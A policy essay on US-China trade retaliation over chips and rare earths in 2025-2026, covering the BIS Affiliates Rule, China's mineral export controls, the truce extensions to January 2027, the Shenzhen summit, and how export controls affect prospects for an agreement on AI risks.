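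China tried this twice before the autumn of 2025. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in response to the Biden administration's chip controls, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). In April 2025, during the tariff war, it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which keep magnets working at high temperatures. The resulting shortage led Ford to stop production at a Chicago plant for a week in May. In July the US government withdrew a new licence requirement for chip design software and agreed to license sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the H20 decision was part of the deal over magnets.

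### Autumn 2025

The Entity List had generally covered only the companies it named, so a listed company could buy American goods through a separate subsidiary until BIS noticed. On 30 September 2025 BIS published the Affiliates Rule to stop this. According to a later Federal Register notice, the rule automatically restricted any company in which listed companies together held, directly or indirectly, a stake of at least 50%. If one listed company owned 30% of a trading firm and another owned 25%, the rule covered the firm because their combined stake was 55%.

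The rule changed little for accelerators, because BIS already required a licence to sell them to any company with a Chinese parent. It mattered more for ordinary electronics and parts for chipmaking tools. It also reached companies in allied countries, such as the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia, whose Chinese owner, Wingtech, was on the Entity List.

China responded nine days later by adding five more rare earths to its controls, along with processing equipment, some battery and graphite materials, and certain industrial diamonds. It also claimed authority over goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, which Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) describes as a form of control the United States has long used on semiconductors.

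| American method | Chinese version, October 2025 |
|---|---|
| The de minimis rule covers foreign products above a set share of controlled American content, usually 25% | Foreign-made magnets and other listed products need a Chinese licence if listed Chinese materials make up at least 0.1% of their value |
| The foreign direct product rule covers goods made abroad with American technology | Certain goods made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology need a Chinese licence |
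| The Affiliates Rule covers companies at least 50% owned by listed ones | China will in principle refuse exports to companies at least 50% owned by buyers on its own lists |
| BIS asks what the buyer will use the item for | China reviews exports case by case if the buyer will use them for advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses |

At the 0.1% threshold, a German company selling $10,000 worth of magnets would have needed Beijing's permission if they contained $10 worth of listed Chinese material. Under a 25% rule, the figure would have been $2,500.

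China could expect foreign companies to obey its rules because they need continued supplies, which is also why TSMC obeys American rules. Any country that dominates an input others cannot quickly replace can therefore exercise jurisdiction over foreign goods. Supporters of vertical reach rarely count the risk that other countries will copy the method among its drawbacks.

President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff, then met Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October, where they agreed to a truce. BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year from 10 November. China suspended the October controls and the gallium ban for about as long, but kept the licence requirement it introduced in April for the seven rare earths.

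### After the year ran out

The Affiliates Rule was due to return automatically on 10 November 2026, when the American suspension ended, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the date to 10 January 2027. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that China extended its own suspension to the same day. The Affiliates Rule has so far applied for only about six weeks.

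| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US Affiliates Rule | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| US rule on remote access and five countries | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| Chinese licences for seven rare earths | In force since April 2025 |
| Chinese rare-earth controls of October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Chinese ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US | Suspended until 27 January 2027, except for military users |

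BIS estimated that suspending the Affiliates Rule for a year would spare exporters 245 licence applications. This figure probably understates the suspension's effect, because many exporters would have dropped an affected customer without applying. Still, Washington seems to have given up a useful measure against evasion rather than one of its main controls on AI chips.

Both governments kept adding measures that the truce did not cover. In June 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted more Chinese companies, and China put export controls on ten American ones, as Kok (2026) reports in *China moves against US rare earth, defence firms in ‘calibrated’ response*. Seth (2026), in *US-China rare earth clash 2.0?*, adds that China also restricted 46 American firms from selling to the Chinese government. In August China tightened export controls on drones and their components, began a security review of imported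 printers and copiers, and placed six American entities on its countermeasure list, according to China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026).

### The Shenzhen meeting

The November 2026 rule on remote access took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's foreign ministry had called the rule "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), though China's own suspended rules apply the same kind of jurisdiction to foreign goods. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, as Global Times reported in *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

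The hour-long meeting on 19 November changed none of these controls. The Reuters report *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (AsiaOne, 2026) notes that Beijing's account of the talks mentioned neither chip controls nor rare earths. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", a framework they had already announced in May.

The main result on AI was an agreement between the leaders that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons. Bessent did not describe any way to check compliance. The two governments left the tariff truce for the leaders' next meeting, at the G20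 summit in Miami in mid-December.

A few days later, China could have retaliated simply by letting the suspension of its gallium ban expire. Instead, it extended the suspension by two months on 24 November. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) quotes a Chinese trade researcher who called this a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility". Xi also has reasons to want calm before a leadership congress in 2027, and Chinese officials wanted to see how strictly BIS would enforce its new rule.

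Strict enforcement could deprive China of much of its advanced computing power. The Straits Times cites an IFP forecast that rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of that power by the end of 2027, with smuggling adding another 7%. Beijing's restraint in November is therefore weak evidence that it will accept the rule. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said China keeps a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington goes further, and the defence bill before Congress would go further.

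### What the threats achieved

China's threats have worked best when rare earths were running short. During the 2025 shortages, they helped China win the withdrawal of the software controls, licences for the H20 and the suspension of the Affiliates Rule. Nvidia was also lobbying for the H20 licences, so rare earths were not the only reason for that decision. In November 2026 China only made threats, and the remote-access rule went ahead. The administration was under pressure at home after losing the midterm elections and after Jensen Huang's resignation, and backing down would have hurt it politically.

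American threats had mixed results as well. China never applied its October 2025 controls on foreign goods, but it kept the April licences, and rare-earth shipments remain far below their earlier level. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, told Reuters that Beijing had learned to keep its promises "step by step".

China's controls also take effect faster than America's. A car factory that runs out of magnets stops within weeks, and its owner appeals to the White House. A Chinese lab that cannot buy more accelerators keeps using the ones it has and falls behind over months or years. China's controls therefore do more visible damage in a short confrontation, even if the American ones matter more in the long run. Stockpiling magnets and minerals would reduce that advantage and is probably a much smaller sacrifice than the concessions Washington made in 2025.

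### Whether denial creates other suppliers

Opponents of American chip controls argue that a country cut off from a product learns to make it. China's mineral controls test that argument with the roles reversed. In 2010 China restricted rare-earth exports, and shipments to Japan stopped for a time during a territorial dispute. Japan helped pay for a new producer, the Australian company Lynas, and cut its dependence on Chinese supplies from about 90% to about 60% over the following decade. China's share of world mining fell from about 97% in 2010 to about 70% in 2024.

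Refining has hardly spread beyond China. After some fifteen years China still does more than 90% of it, and no company elsewhere separated dysprosium commercially until Lynas did in May 2025. China began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024, and it still produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, according to The Straits Times. Denying buyers these materials did create other suppliers, but slowly and mostly at the easier stages of production.

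Prices explain much of the delay. Rare earth prices soared in 2011 and then fell back, and Molycorp, which had reopened the main American mine, went bankrupt in 2015. This supports Huang's view that renewed sales can hold back a rival. But low prices held back the American industry because Washington let Molycorp fail, and Beijing would be unlikely to let Huawei fail.

Washington changed its approach in July 2025, when the Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials, which now owns Molycorp's old mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. The company plans to start up a large factory in 2028 that would bring its capacity to 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year. China makes well over 200,000 tonnes, so even if MP Materials succeeds, it would make less than 5% as much as China by the end of the decade. Other projects will add to that, and military users need only a small part of the total.

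MP Materials was one of the ten companies China restricted in June 2026. The restriction bars Chinese suppliers from selling it goods with military uses, and the suspended October controls also cover processing equipment. China is thus trying to slow the development of alternatives to its rare earths by withholding the equipment and goods needed to produce them, as Washington does with chips by withholding lithography machines from SMIC.

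The comparison has limits. Other countries gave up rare-earth refining, which is old chemistry, largely because it was dirty and unprofitable, and for most of the past fifteen years their governments made little effort to bring it back. China has tried much harder to replace foreign chips, but it also faces a harder technical problem. The slow progress in rare earths therefore gives supporters of chip controls some reason to think that replacing foreign chips will take many years.

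### Beijing's controls on AI technology

China has since proposed to restrict exports of its own AI technology. A draft catalogue of 16 October 2026 would add 40 technologies to its export controls, 23 of them in AI, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). China would ban the export of 14 of the 40, including core technologies of large models trained on the state's key sensitive data, and restrict the other 26. The draft also lists design technologies for AI chips with stacked or closely joined dies, a field in which Huawei is investing heavily.

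AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would exempt technology that developers have already published. It would cover companies that deploy a restricted model abroad, but not foreigners who use one over the internet. This leaves a gap much like the one BIS closed in November for rented chips. China has good reason to leave it open, because Chinese companies want foreign customers.

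Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* describes the draft controls as routine and not aimed at any country. The controls would probably do little as retaliation, since American companies have good models of their own and can already download many Chinese ones. They may do more to keep Chinese start-ups from moving their technology abroad.

### Controls and an agreement on AI risks

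Some critics worry less about minerals than that the controls will make an agreement on the dangers of AI less likely. If China accepts a slowdown while it is short of chips, it may lock in its disadvantage. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that American calls for a slowdown have come across in China as an attempt to keep the US lead. Amodei's proposal made that reading easy because it combined a slowdown with requests for tighter controls.

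The controls would also make an agreement harder to verify. Each government would have to declare where its large clusters are. A Chinese company with smuggled chips could not disclose its clusters without exposing its suppliers, and Beijing may be unwilling to show Washington where the next controls would hurt most.

Supporters reply that a country with nothing to offer gets no agreement. The 2025 truce is some evidence for this, since the Affiliates Rule gave Washington something to trade. But Washington traded it for relief from controls that China had imposed days after the rule, which left both countries roughly where they had been in September. Nobody has yet traded a chip control for a commitment on AI safety. Supporters also have to choose between keeping a control permanently to preserve the American lead and giving it up in a bargain.

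Talks on AI have continued while the controls tightened. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi's May meeting produced no signed agreement. In September the two countries held their first AI dialogue under Trump and agreed to set up a safety channel, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) and *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News). The controls do not prevent such steps, but neither side has to give up any computing power to take them.

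A larger deal faces obstacles besides export controls. Ten days before the September summit, Trump wrote that the only guardrail America needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and China's foreign ministry dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering". In *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) considers a sweeping slowdown unlikely but sees an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks.

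The terms of a deal could remove some of China's objection. Suppose the United States has nine units of computing power and China has one. A freeze on new chips would preserve that ratio. A limit on the size of any single training run, set at a level China can reach, would let both countries train equally large models, although the United States could still run nine times as many copies. China would have more reason to accept the limit than the freeze, and the United States would give up part of its lead without shipping any chips.

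If Washington did want to offer China computing power in a deal, rented chips would be better to offer than exported ones. An operator in Johor can cut off a Chinese customer the day the deal collapses, while an H200 in Shanghai would keep working. BIS already decides which large rentals to allow.
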